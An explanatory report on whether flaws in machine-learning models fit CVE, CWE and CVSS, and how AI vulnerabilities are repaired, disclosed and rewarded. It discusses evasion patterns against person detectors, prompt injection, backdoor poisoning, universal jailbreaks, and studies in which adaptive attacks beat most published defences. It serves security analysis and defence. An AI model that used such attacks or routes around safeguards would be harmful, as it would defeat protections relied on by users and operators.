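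MD5 had some of the same problems, since many products used it and not all of them were exposed to attack. But its number came with clear advice to switch to a different algorithm. A company couldn't stop using gradient descent without giving up most of modern machine learning. "Weakness" is therefore the better word for VU#425163, and a team can then ask whether it creates a vulnerability in a particular product.

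Spring and colleagues didn't make a final recommendation. They thought that either the rules or the analysts' intuitions would have to change.

### Two detectors and a T-shirt

A trained model is easier to treat as a product because it is a versioned file that people can download and that may stay in use for years. Spring and colleagues based their second thought experiment on a T-shirt pattern, designed by Xu and others, that helps its wearer evade programs that detect people in images. The pattern worked on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, both trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Spring and colleagues called the imaginary vulnerability number "CVE-tee".

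Numbering a model allows a security team to give more specific advice. For gradient descent, the team can only suggest general measures, such as filtering inputs. For CVE-tee, it could recommend that a site using one of the detectors require everyone to wear a uniform and have people enforce the rule. The site could also switch to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared pictures, because a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

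Deciding which files the number covers is harder. The first public version of Faster R-CNN was for MATLAB, a programming environment for numerical work. A Python version followed, and other people rebuilt the detector for several machine-learning libraries. Each version has its own trained models, from which developers have trained others. Spring and colleagues note that tracking them all would be a considerable task.

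Their single number for both detectors is also questionable. Under the 2020 rules, several products could share a number because they shared vulnerable code, but Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 are different designs that had only their training photographs in common. They might need separate numbers, or the number might belong to COCO. Spring and colleagues leave open whether the training data or the framework for building the model would be a better thing to number.

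Suppose another team prints a hat that hides its wearer from YOLOv2. By the test described in the first section, the hat needs a new number if the two problems have separate fixes. An authority that is unsure whether they do should use one number for both, and it usually would be unsure with a neural network. CVE-tee would then mean that patterns on clothing can fool YOLOv2, which security teams should probably assume about any detector.

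According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses. Every published model would therefore have at least one open vulnerability number. Yet they expected no more than several hundred such numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE numbers assigned in 2019. Both statements can be true only if authorities assign numbers to a small selection of models, presumably the popular ones. Spring and colleagues thought that giving every model a number might usefully warn people to be careful, but a warning that applies to every model doesn't help anyone choose between them. They also worried that researchers would stop sharing models if a number seemed to discredit their work.

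A model's mistakes may already have received a vulnerability number. CVE-2019-8760 is a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a device when it recognises the owner's face. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". This case had much of what gradient descent and the T-shirt lacked, since Apple owned the models and could send customers new ones, and nobody disputes the policy that only the owner's face should unlock the device.

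The precedent is limited. Apple didn't publish details of its response, so outsiders can't tell whether the new models removed the problem or only made it rarer. The number also identifies a flaw in Apple's software, which people use as a whole, rather than in a model file that can be downloaded separately.

### How a wrong answer scores 10.0

A security team that receives a numbered vulnerability usually wants a severity score too. The scoring system CVSS 3.1 calculates a base score from eight choices. Spring and colleagues made these choices for VU#425163, following the instruction to assume a "reasonable worst case". The last column gives the CVSS value for each choice.

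| Question | Choice | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Network | In some products, attackers can send inputs remotely | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low | A program can carry it out | 0.77 |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None | Some products accept inputs without a login | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? | No | The victim plays no part | 0.85 |
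| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable part? (scope) | Yes | A wrong answer can change what a car or robot does | Selects the formula |
| Effect on confidentiality | None | Left out of this case | 0 |
| Effect on integrity | High | The model gives wrong answers | 0.56 |
| Effect on availability | High | A car could change lanes and crash | 0.56 |

The first step combines the three effects:

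1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064

Because the scope changes, the impact is

7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

The first four values in the table give the ease of attack, or *exploitability*:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The score is 1.08 times the sum of the two:

1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) ≈ 10.42

CVSS caps scores at 10, so the fact that neural networks can misclassify pictures gets a 10.0. The overflow that Slammer used, which let one packet take over a database server, would get 9.8 by the same method, assuming high values for all three effects and no change of scope.

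Spring and colleagues don't think a CVSS score of 10.0 is reasonable, or at least find it out of line with other scores. They suspect CVSS is at fault, since people have also complained that it works poorly for medical devices, robots and industrial control systems.

One problem is that the worst case combines conditions from several products. An attacker might be able to send pictures over the internet to a website that uses the algorithm, and to crash a car that uses it by putting a sticker on the road. The score then combines the website's easy access with the car's severe harm, even if no single product has both. An analyst scoring a flaw in one product can check what an attacker can reach and what would happen next, but an algorithm can end up in any product, so the analyst has to imagine one.

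The score changes a great deal when the analyst picks a particular use. These are base scores under the same formula:

| Use of the model | Choices that differ from the first case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No particular use | None | 10.0 |
| A system in which the harm stays within the vulnerable part | Scope unchanged | 9.1 |
| A car, if the analyst counts a sticker on the road as a physical attack | Physical attack vector | 7.3 |
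| An online photo album that sorts one picture wrongly | Scope unchanged, low integrity effect, no availability effect | 5.3 |

In CVSS terms, these results range from "medium" to "critical". The third row is debatable because CVSS uses "physical" for attackers who touch or handle the vulnerable component, and someone who puts a sticker on the road doesn't touch the car.

Numbering individual models would not remove the difficulty. YOLOv2 is a specific file, but people can use it to count customers or to guard a gate. Spring and colleagues expect the worst-case rule to put most models above 9.0. Such scores would not help a team with 50 models, all rated critical, decide which to deal with first. CVSS lets owners adjust a score to their own circumstances, and its guidance warns against setting priorities by the base score alone, but many organisations still rely heavily on that score.

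Version 4.0 of CVSS, from 2023, drops the question about scope and rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems that depend on it. An analyst can therefore record a wrong answer from the model and a crash of the car as different effects. It also has an optional entry for danger to human safety, which an analyst using 3.1 has to record as something like a loss of availability. But the analyst still has to decide whether to assume that the model is in a car.

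OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System mainly concerns AI agents. It supplements a CVSS score with features such as an agent's autonomy and access to tools. These features belong to a finished system, so they help little in scoring an algorithm or a downloaded classifier. Spring and colleagues favour an earlier proposal by Spring and others, in which each organisation answers questions about its own exposure to decide how soon to act. The photo album's owner and the carmaker could then reasonably reach different decisions about the same flaw.

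### What later rules changed

The CVE Program rewrote its rules in version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024. It has since revised them twice, in May 2025 (version 4.1.0) and August 2026 (version 4.2.0). The 2024 and 2026 versions define a vulnerability the same way, and the second half of the definition still covers any violation of a security policy.

Several provisions of the 2024 version are relevant to the two thought experiments. A numbering authority must not assign or refuse a number solely because of the type of technology, such as machine learning. It should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, so it should not refuse VU#425163 a number for lack of a fix. That number would still cause trouble for companies that promise to fix everything. The 2024 version also keeps the rule that one number covers a specification that cannot be used securely.

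The CVE Program also accepted that changes in the world can create a vulnerability. Its examples are faster computers, which made some old cryptography insecure, and changing attitudes to unencrypted protocols. A detector might likewise gain a vulnerability when somebody uses it to guard a gate, as in the earlier argument about buildings and aeroplanes.

Another provision discourages giving numbers to adversarial examples. Getting past a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. The rule was probably meant for products such as virus scanners, which always miss some malicious files, but read literally it also covers the T-shirt. The supplier of a person detector claims that it finds people, but probably hasn't promised that it finds people wearing that particular shirt. Face ID is different because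 the attacker wants a lock to accept them, which is more like defeating a password check than evading a detector.

### The case for numbering only the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposals to give a model a vulnerability number describe something other than a vulnerability in the model. Some describe bugs in the software that loads or serves the model, like the TensorFlow flaws discussed earlier. Others concern tampering with files or data on their way to the user, which NVIDIA would handle by checking where they came from. The rest describe "statistical behaviors", such as memorising training data or being easy to fool, which NVIDIA says application developers should plan for.

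NVIDIA compares these behaviours to *blind SQL injection*, in which an attacker sends a database many crafted queries through a website and learns a secret one bit at a time from how the website responds. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed on the queries. Similarly, a model that answers an attacker's thousand questions is working as it does for any other user. If the answers let the attacker copy the model, the service should have limited the number of questions or returned less detail.

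NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether to number a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem particular to this model, so that a number would help its users find and fix it?

NVIDIA expects that learning algorithms and trained models can almost never be given a vulnerability number. The one partial exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned to plant a backdoor. The poisoned file is distinct, so users can look for it and remove it. A number may help them do this, although NVIDIA thinks that checking the file's origin is often better. This exception agrees with the 2024 rules, which let an authority treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

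The people who run the numbering program tend to agree. Its AI Working Group presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board (2025) on 1 October 2025 to help organisations decide when flaws in products that use AI should get numbers. The group gave examples including prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, and emphasised that most problems arise in applications. The Board asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. It is unclear whether the playbook was ever published.

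Some suppliers have gone further in their own policies. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its products but excludes what it calls "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks and false statements by the model, which it asks people to report elsewhere. It also generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. A flaw in a model that runs only on those servers would therefore usually get no number even if OpenAI didn't exclude model behaviour. The CVE Program doesn't require this second limit. Its 2024 rules include a label for products that exist only as hosted services, so vulnerabilities in them can be numbered.

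### The case for numbering some models

Yonatan Keller of the security company Zafran takes the other side in *No CVE, no problem?*. He argues that CVE numbers let defenders connect warnings, scanners and patches from different suppliers, and that flaws in AI have no equivalent. He thinks this leads to inconsistent reporting and uneven repair. Zafran sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but the problem he describes is real. Two companies that use the same downloaded model may both discover the same dangerous behaviour and have no common name for it.

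NVIDIA's case also depends on a narrow account of the rules. NVIDIA summarises a vulnerability as a weakness that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the half of the definition about security policy. A model that works as trained can still have a vulnerability under that half.

The rules also don't require a flaw to be particular to one product. When many products contain the same vulnerable library, they share the library's number, and each product's customers can look it up. A model that many applications download has much the same role as a library. If only applications could receive numbers, a flaw shared by 300 applications might need 300 numbers, and the developer of another application that uses the model might not hear of it. A library differs from a model, though, in that its supplier can usually release a corrected version for every product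 to install.

Some failures could pass NVIDIA's second question even without a planted backdoor. Nakkiran's network-specific adversarial examples, described earlier, rarely fooled a newly trained network. Users who had to defend against those particular images could use a vulnerability number to identify exactly which model to replace, but not to determine whether the replacement was any safer against new adversarial examples.

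A planted backdoor and a trigger the model learned by accident can also look the same to the model's users. If a detector ignores anyone with a yellow square on their chest, users need to know which version does this, whether or not someone planted the flaw. NVIDIA's exception depends on the attacker's intent, but NVIDIA justifies it on the grounds that the poisoned file is a distinct thing people can track, and that reason applies to both cases.

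NVIDIA is probably right about most reports. Users should already assume that a model can be fooled, or that someone can copy it by asking enough questions, so a vulnerability number that records only this gives them no new information. NVIDIA's argument is weaker when a specific, repeatable failure belongs to an identifiable version of a model and users can avoid it by changing to another version. Few published cases are that clear. Face ID may be the best of them, but it fits both views because the model caused the failure and the number went to the product that used it.

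### The types of weakness for AI

The CWE list already had a suitable entry, CWE-1039, for the analysts who wanted to classify VU#425163 as a weakness. That entry is broader than either thought experiment, since a particular algorithm or model could be an example of it.

Spring and colleagues suggested treating the 11 kinds of attack in the Microsoft and Harvard list as candidates for the CWE list. Only altered inputs had an entry at the time, which left at least ten to write. By April 2026, CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contained four entries:

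| Entry | What the product does wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It fails to detect or handle inputs altered to mislead automatic recognition | A gate's camera program misses a person in a patterned T-shirt |
| CWE-1426 | It doesn't check enough whether a generative model's output meets its security, content or privacy policy | An application runs code from a chatbot without checking it |
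| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts so that a model can't tell instructions from user input (prompt injection) | The chatbot that wrote a pirate poem |
| CWE-1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | A medical assistant with the randomness of its answers set too high |

CWE-1426 was added to the CWE list in July 2024, according to the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2024). CWE (2025) announced CWE-1434 in September 2025. None of the three newer entries covers poisoning, model stealing or membership inference, which were all on the Microsoft and Harvard list.

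All four entries describe a fault in the product, even when a model is the part that goes wrong. CWE-1426 describes generative models as impossible to control directly and defines the weakness as the product's failure to check their output. This is close to NVIDIA's position. CWE-1434 again uses the error rate as a standard, since it applies when the rate of bad outputs is "unacceptably high". The entry can't define what is acceptable for a given product, so someone has to write that policy before applying it.

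CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (CWE-1448) groups these entries with ordinary software flaws. It is a "view", a collection of entries for a particular audience, and it has two categories. CWE-1446 contains the four entries above, and CWE-1447, described earlier, contains 13 general software weaknesses. One of those 13, running a program with more privileges than it needs, has the alternative name "Excessive Agency", a phrase people now use for AI agents with too much power.

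The categories overlap. Three of the four AI entries are also in CWE-1447, which is described as containing weaknesses that are common in products without AI. Yet one of those entries, failing to check a generative model's output, can occur only in a product that uses a generative model. Analysts are not allowed to classify an actual vulnerability with a category or view number, so they have to choose one of the weaknesses inside it.

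A note in version 4.20 helps explain why there are so few AI entries. According to CWE, it is still difficult to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses that make them possible, and much of the research concentrates on the attacks. "Model stealing", for example, describes what an attacker does. The weakness might be that the service answers too many queries, that it reveals exact probabilities, or that the model is simple enough to copy from a few answers. Each weakness would need its own entry and advice. The weakness behind SQL injection is easy to identify because the attack has one well-known cause.

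The same note plays down a point researchers often stress, that a model's behaviour, unlike that of other software, comes from data and not from written code. CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whatever produced it, so a weakness can come from data as well as from code or configuration. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability is similar in this respect.

CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October 2026. The new version renamed categories "groupings", because people had long confused them with "classes", the CWE term for very general weaknesses. More usefully for AI, entries can now refer to stages of AI system development when they explain how a weakness arises and how to detect and reduce it. A flaw that enters through training data doesn't fit very well into the usual stages of software development. An entry can also list several stages at which a weakness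 arises or developers can detect it.

Version 5.0 also lets writers state which aspect of a product an entry concerns, such as its behaviour or a resource it uses, and mark two entries as overlapping. Writers of AI entries can therefore describe unclear cases more fully, but they still have no test in these changes for separating an attack from the weakness behind it.

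## What does it mean to fix or disclose a flaw in a model?

People who look up a vulnerability number usually want to know which patch to install. An engineer could confirm that the SQL Server patch worked by reading the new code. Nobody can currently repair a large trained model with that much certainty. Developers choose between several partial repairs, which they often also call "fixes" or "patches".

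### Five repairs and what else they change

Suppose a camera program at a gate fails to detect anyone who wears a certain patterned T-shirt. The obvious repair is to photograph people in the shirt, label the pictures "person" and train the model further. The model will probably learn to detect people in that shirt, but an attacker can calculate a new pattern against the new parameters. The extra training may also change other answers, so that the program reports a person whenever a patterned curtain is in view. Developers therefore have to repeat their old tests as well as check that the program detects people in the shirt.

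In *adversarial training*, the computer attacks the model throughout training and looks for parameters that keep the average loss low even after the worst permitted change to each input. It works roughly like this:

1. The computer takes a few training photographs.
2. For each one, it uses gradients to look for the permitted change that raises the loss most.
3. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed photographs.
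4. It repeats the process with other photographs, calculating new changes against the new parameters.

Step 4 distinguishes this method from training on a fixed collection of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that for image models, only this kind of training has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kind of change used in training. A detector hardened against faint pixel changes might still miss the T-shirt. Bieringer and colleagues note that verification methods can reliably confirm the result for small networks. However, this training may reduce accuracy, because it can push a program to ignore an accurate but fragile measurement, like the one in the earlier cats and dogs example.

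An *input filter* is a separate program, often another trained model, that inspects inputs before the main model receives them. It leaves the main model as easy to fool as before. Suppose an email service handles a million messages a day, and 100 of them contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless messages would stop 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages a day. A less strict filter would block fewer harmless messages but let more attacks through.

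A developer can also change the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before every conversation, for example by adding that an assistant must not obey text in emails. This takes minutes, but the model may still follow instructions that an attacker plants in an email. The new sentence also becomes part of the input in every conversation, so the assistant might start to refuse when its owner asks it to do what a colleague's email requests.

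Finally, the developer can leave the model unchanged and reduce its permissions, as David C and Thacker recommend as a defense against prompt injection. An engineer can check the new limits by reading the code, but the product may lose a feature.

| Repair | Does it remove the flaw? | What else may change | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Usually | Usually little | Read the code and run the exploit again |
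| Retraining on the failing inputs | For those inputs, perhaps; new ones may work | Any other answer | Repeat old tests and look for new attacks |
| Adversarial training | No, but it lowers the success rate of the attacks it covers | Accuracy, and the cost of training | Fresh attacks, or a proof for small networks |
| Input filter | No, it blocks some attacks | Harmless inputs get blocked | Attacks designed against the filter, and a count of false alarms |
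| Changed system prompt | No, it may lower the success rate | Answers in every conversation | Many repeated trials |
| Reduced permissions | Not from the model, but it can remove one harmful result | The product does less | Read the code and test the rules |

Reducing a model's permissions only mitigates the model's weakness, but it can fix a particular vulnerability in the product if it blocks the only way to cause the harm.

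### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Developers have often overestimated how well repairs that rely on a model work because they tested them on old attacks. Testing against a fixed list of attacks shows whether a defence stops what people have already tried. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, and changes it based on how well it worked.

The 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked included most of the repairs in the table. Three relied on the wording of prompts, three on extra training, four on filters and two on a test that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Against two of the prompt-based defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against one of the models given extra training, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks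 to 96 percent with adaptive ones. The most resistant filter still let through 71 percent of adaptive attacks.

The attackers included programs and more than 500 people who joined an online competition. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of scenarios, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

The results don't show how hard these attacks would be for an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all. The automated search also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, since filters stop some unskilled attackers. But they argue that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that researchers can only try hard to break it and fail.

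Tests published in 2026 support the same conclusion, though not always as strongly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average attack success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. The gap was only 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. The paper attributes part of the failure to defences that judge each piece of text separately, without checking whether an action serves the user's task.

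A model's resistance to attack depends on the attacker's budget as well as the method. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87 percent of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, but only 66 percent at the largest budget. A developer's claim that a model "resists 87 percent of attacks" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the attacker's budget.

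Defences in ordinary code have done better than those that rely on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was application code that checked each response before delivery, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check probably suits secrets especially well, because a programmer knows in advance what must not get out, but it couldn't detect whether a hidden line in a CV had raised the candidate's score.

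Progent controls an agent's actions from outside the model, which is closer to reducing permissions than to fixing the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers designed attacks against their own system and reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent. The attacks targeted the step in which a language model updates Progent's rules, so a defence outside the agent's model can still depend on a language model.

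### "Zero-day", "affected version" and "reproducible"

The word "zero-day" is useful because it describes a temporary emergency, which begins when a vulnerability becomes public without a patch and ends when the supplier releases one. If nobody knows how to remove a model's weakness, every published attack on it would be a zero-day indefinitely, and security teams could no longer use the word to identify what is urgent. The word is still useful for the software around a model, where a flaw like the one in Claude Code's command parser would be a zero-day if it became public before the update.

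A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter for all its customers at once, whereas Microsoft had to rely on each SQL Server user to install the patch. A company that has published a model's parameters can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

In software, "affected version" normally means a range of releases, such as "before 2.11.1". The supplier of a hosted model may change the parameters, system prompt, filter or randomness settings without renaming the model or telling anyone. A report that names only the model may therefore describe a system that no longer exists. Bieringer and colleagues want exact identifiers for models and data, and want them to be visible to anyone reporting a flaw, including ordinary users. Until suppliers provide these identifiers, a reporter can at least add the date and the connected tools to the details recommended earlier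 for prompts that work only sometimes.

If a prompt works in five of ten attempts on Monday and three of ten on Friday, the supplier may have changed something, or the difference may be chance. If the true success rate were still 50 percent, the prompt would succeed three times or fewer in about 17 percent of ten-attempt tests. It would succeed at most once in only about 1 percent of them, so chance would be a poor explanation for a single success on Friday. Even then, the reporter wouldn't know whether the supplier had repaired the flaw or changed something else that happened to affect the prompt.

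Suppliers have started to account for the randomness of model behaviour in their rules. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March, pays for prompt injections that take over a user's agent, but only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not specify the number of attempts. If OpenAI's staff tried each attack ten times and required five successes, they would reject about 38 percent of attacks that work half the time and accept about 37 percent of those that work only 40 percent of the time.

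The threshold also measures how reliably an attack works, which is different from how dangerous it is. Planted text that works one time in ten would fail OpenAI's test, even though an attacker who sent it to 1,000 assistants could expect to take over about 100 of them. The rule makes sense as a way to limit how many reports staff must check, but a security team shouldn't treat 50 percent as the point at which a flaw becomes real.

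### Publishing first or telling the supplier first

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells the supplier about a vulnerability, the supplier gets an agreed period to prepare a fix, and the public learns of the vulnerability afterwards. The delay keeps attackers from learning of the flaw while customers are still unprotected.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues described a different custom among machine-learning researchers, a "zero notification paradigm" in which they posted papers about attacks without warning the people who had developed or used the algorithm. Some security researchers do the same on principle, but they are a minority in most communities. Spring and colleagues expected the two customs to clash if authorities began giving vulnerability numbers to algorithms. They doubted that academics, who are under pressure to publish quickly, would agree to wait.

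The custom had some justification. Someone who discovers that a training method produces fragile models has no single supplier to tell, and no list shows which products use the method. Delaying publication also achieves little if nobody can prepare a fix. These reasons are weaker for an attack on one company's chatbot, because the supplier is obvious and can at least add a filter or remove a permission.

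*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes how Boucher and others warned suppliers that hidden characters could mislead several commercial language-processing models. The researchers received little response, and most of the suppliers didn't fix the problem at the time.

It has since become easier to find someone to report a flaw to. Piao and colleagues traced old versions of suppliers' policies and found few changes concerning AI before 2023, but at least 20 companies made such changes in 2024. They record that Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted "prompt injection" reports in June 2020, but that date looks doubtful because Willison proposed the name more than two years later.

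Researchers' habits seem to have changed most for flaws in products. For instance, Paul showed that a link could leak a user's data. The repair was clear, and Anthropic later stopped Claude from following links. Publishing general attacks on models without a private waiting period still appears common. Nasr and colleagues told the companies whose models they used about the purpose and scope of their competition, but they don't describe a delay for repairs. They argue that withholding the results would have been more dangerous, because developers would keep trusting weak defences. Nobody in these sources has counted how many researchers warn suppliers first, so the size of the change is unknown.

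### What suppliers agree to look at

A researcher who wants to warn a supplier first has to find out whether the supplier counts the problem as a vulnerability. To study this, Piao and colleagues selected 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for reporting policies on the companies' websites, on *bug bounty* platforms (where companies pay for reports), and through web searches.

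Piao and colleagues found a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, or at least a reporting address, at 168 of 264 companies. The other 96, or 36 percent, had no public way to report a vulnerability. About 40 percent of the companies offered rewards. Only 48, or 18 percent, mentioned AI-related flaws. The researchers divided those policies into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. Two of the researchers first sorted the same 100 passages independently, with an agreement of 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

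The next table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

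The counts are so small that one company's policy change can shift a percentage substantially. Still, the companies clearly preferred flaws with a familiar victim, such as a customer whose data leaks or a supplier whose model someone copies. Explaining why they excluded certain flaws, eight companies said the flaws had too little demonstrable effect, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the flaws could not be reproduced, and two said they could not be patched. The study covers what companies wrote, not how they treat the reports they receive.

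In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* stated that the ability to insert text into a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". To count as one, the text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, and effects on the attacker alone were out of scope. By November 2024, the classification Microsoft used defined prompt injection by its "specific security impact".

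Microsoft's classification has three categories. *Inference manipulation* covers attacks on individual answers, such as prompt injection and adversarial examples. *Model manipulation* means poisoning a model during training. *Inferential information disclosure* means working out secrets from a model's answers. If someone instead copies a model file from a badly protected server, Microsoft applies its older rules for ordinary software.

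| What an attacker can do | Microsoft's severity |
|---|---|
| Use injected text or an altered input to steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges, with no action by the user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks something | Important |
| Use injected text or an altered input only to influence the output | No security rating; Microsoft assesses the content separately |
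| Poison a model whose decisions or output affect other users | Critical |
| Poison a model that affects only the attacker | Low |
| Copy a confidential model through its answers | Critical |
| Find out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract the system prompt | Not in scope |

This avoids the problem of the CVSS score for gradient descent, because Microsoft's staff rate what an attacker can do in a product they know. Some cases are less clear. The hidden line in a CV changes a decision that affects other candidates, which was a reason for a higher severity under the 2023 text. Under the later table, the same attack might count only as influencing the output, unless Microsoft regards shortlisting a candidate as an action with the recruiter's privileges.

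Google excluded jailbreaks when it began paying for reports about AI. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Google has separate rules for abuse risks, which are features that people can misuse to cause damage. According to the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability needs a fix, while an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature and needs protections against large-scale misuse. Google introduced a reward program specifically for AI in October 2025, as Arghire reported in SecurityWeek.

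OpenAI's safety program likewise excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as prompts that produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and the reporter can suggest a specific repair. The repair condition favours flaws that resemble software bugs.

Suppliers pay for *universal jailbreaks*, techniques that reliably get forbidden answers to many questions. These are easier to handle than ordinary jailbreaks because the supplier can test each one against a fixed set of questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards. Participants apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and test named versions, so "affected version" has a definite meaning, at least for them. GPT-5.5 was in scope until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 was in scope after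 that.

Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic also asks for universal jailbreaks, particularly ones that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around the model. An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000 for defeating an unreleased version of these filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2026, Anthropic moved reporting of other vulnerabilities to a separate bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

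### Can existing reporting systems be adapted?

Bieringer and colleagues, in their position paper on vulnerability disclosure, call attempts to apply existing reporting methods to AI security "doomed to fail". Their first reason is that other people may need the model and its data to reproduce an attack, but the owner keeps both secret. As a partial solution, they suggest finding the cause and demonstrating it on a public model. For example, if a certain string makes a private language model repeat its training data, a researcher could show the same effect on an open one. This works only if the researcher has identified the right cause.

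Outsiders have difficulty testing a hosted model largely because they have no copy of it, and online services that contain no model present the same difficulty. Confidentiality matters less, because outsiders couldn't read the source code of SQL Server either, but they could test their own copies.

Bieringer and colleagues make a stronger point about ownership. A wrong answer may come from polluted data, from a model that someone else trained, or from code, and it may be impossible to prove which. A company that adapted a downloaded model can blame the original developer, who can blame the data. The researchers recommend recording every model and dataset in a product, much as software suppliers list the libraries they use. People can use such a list to find out whom to contact about a flaw, but not to determine who caused it.

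They also argue that, since nearly all models share the same general weaknesses, reports about AI should record what attackers actually did, which would help developers choose what to test. Each malicious input may count as a separate incident, so there could be too many reports for engineers, lawyers and press officers to discuss individually. Bieringer and colleagues therefore propose *disclosure datasets*, in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. This gives the supplier time to prepare, and developers can use each batch in the next round of training. However, training on a batch may not stop new harmful inputs, as the adaptive attacks show.

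Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report that followed a July 2022 workshop, take the more optimistic view that existing cybersecurity processes can be extended to AI. Spring and colleagues described a precedent in 2020. Makers of medical devices once had little to do with the teams that handle software vulnerabilities. Regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration and a group for sharing information among health organisations helped build a relationship between them, though progress was uneven.

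"Doomed to fail" is too strong for flaws that harm a product's users. Microsoft added AI to its existing severity ratings. Piao and colleagues could examine payments for AI flaws at 33 reward programs, and 20 of them used the same scale as for other flaws. Bieringer and colleagues are more convincing about attacks that only change a model's output. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly excluded these attacks from their ordinary security programs or created separate programs for them.

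### Why some researchers say "flaw"

The separate programs are a practical problem for someone who finds, for example, that a recruitment model gives lower scores to older candidates. The finding is worth reporting, but it involves no attacker and may not violate any security policy. Some researchers, including Longpre and others (2025), prefer the broader word "flaw" so that a reporting system can accept such problems too. Piao and colleagues mention similar calls for reporting that covers bias, misuse and whether a system does what its makers claim. They also found that most public incidents in their sample concerned harmful content, while suppliers and academics mainly dealt with technical vulnerabilities.

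With the broader term "flaw", people can report a problem without first having to prove that it is a vulnerability. OpenAI's safety program similarly accepts issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. But the recipient can't tell from the word "flaw" whether to keep the report secret for a while. Publishing a working prompt injection early may help attackers, whereas keeping quiet about the recruitment model protects nobody from an attack while the model continues to mark down older candidates.
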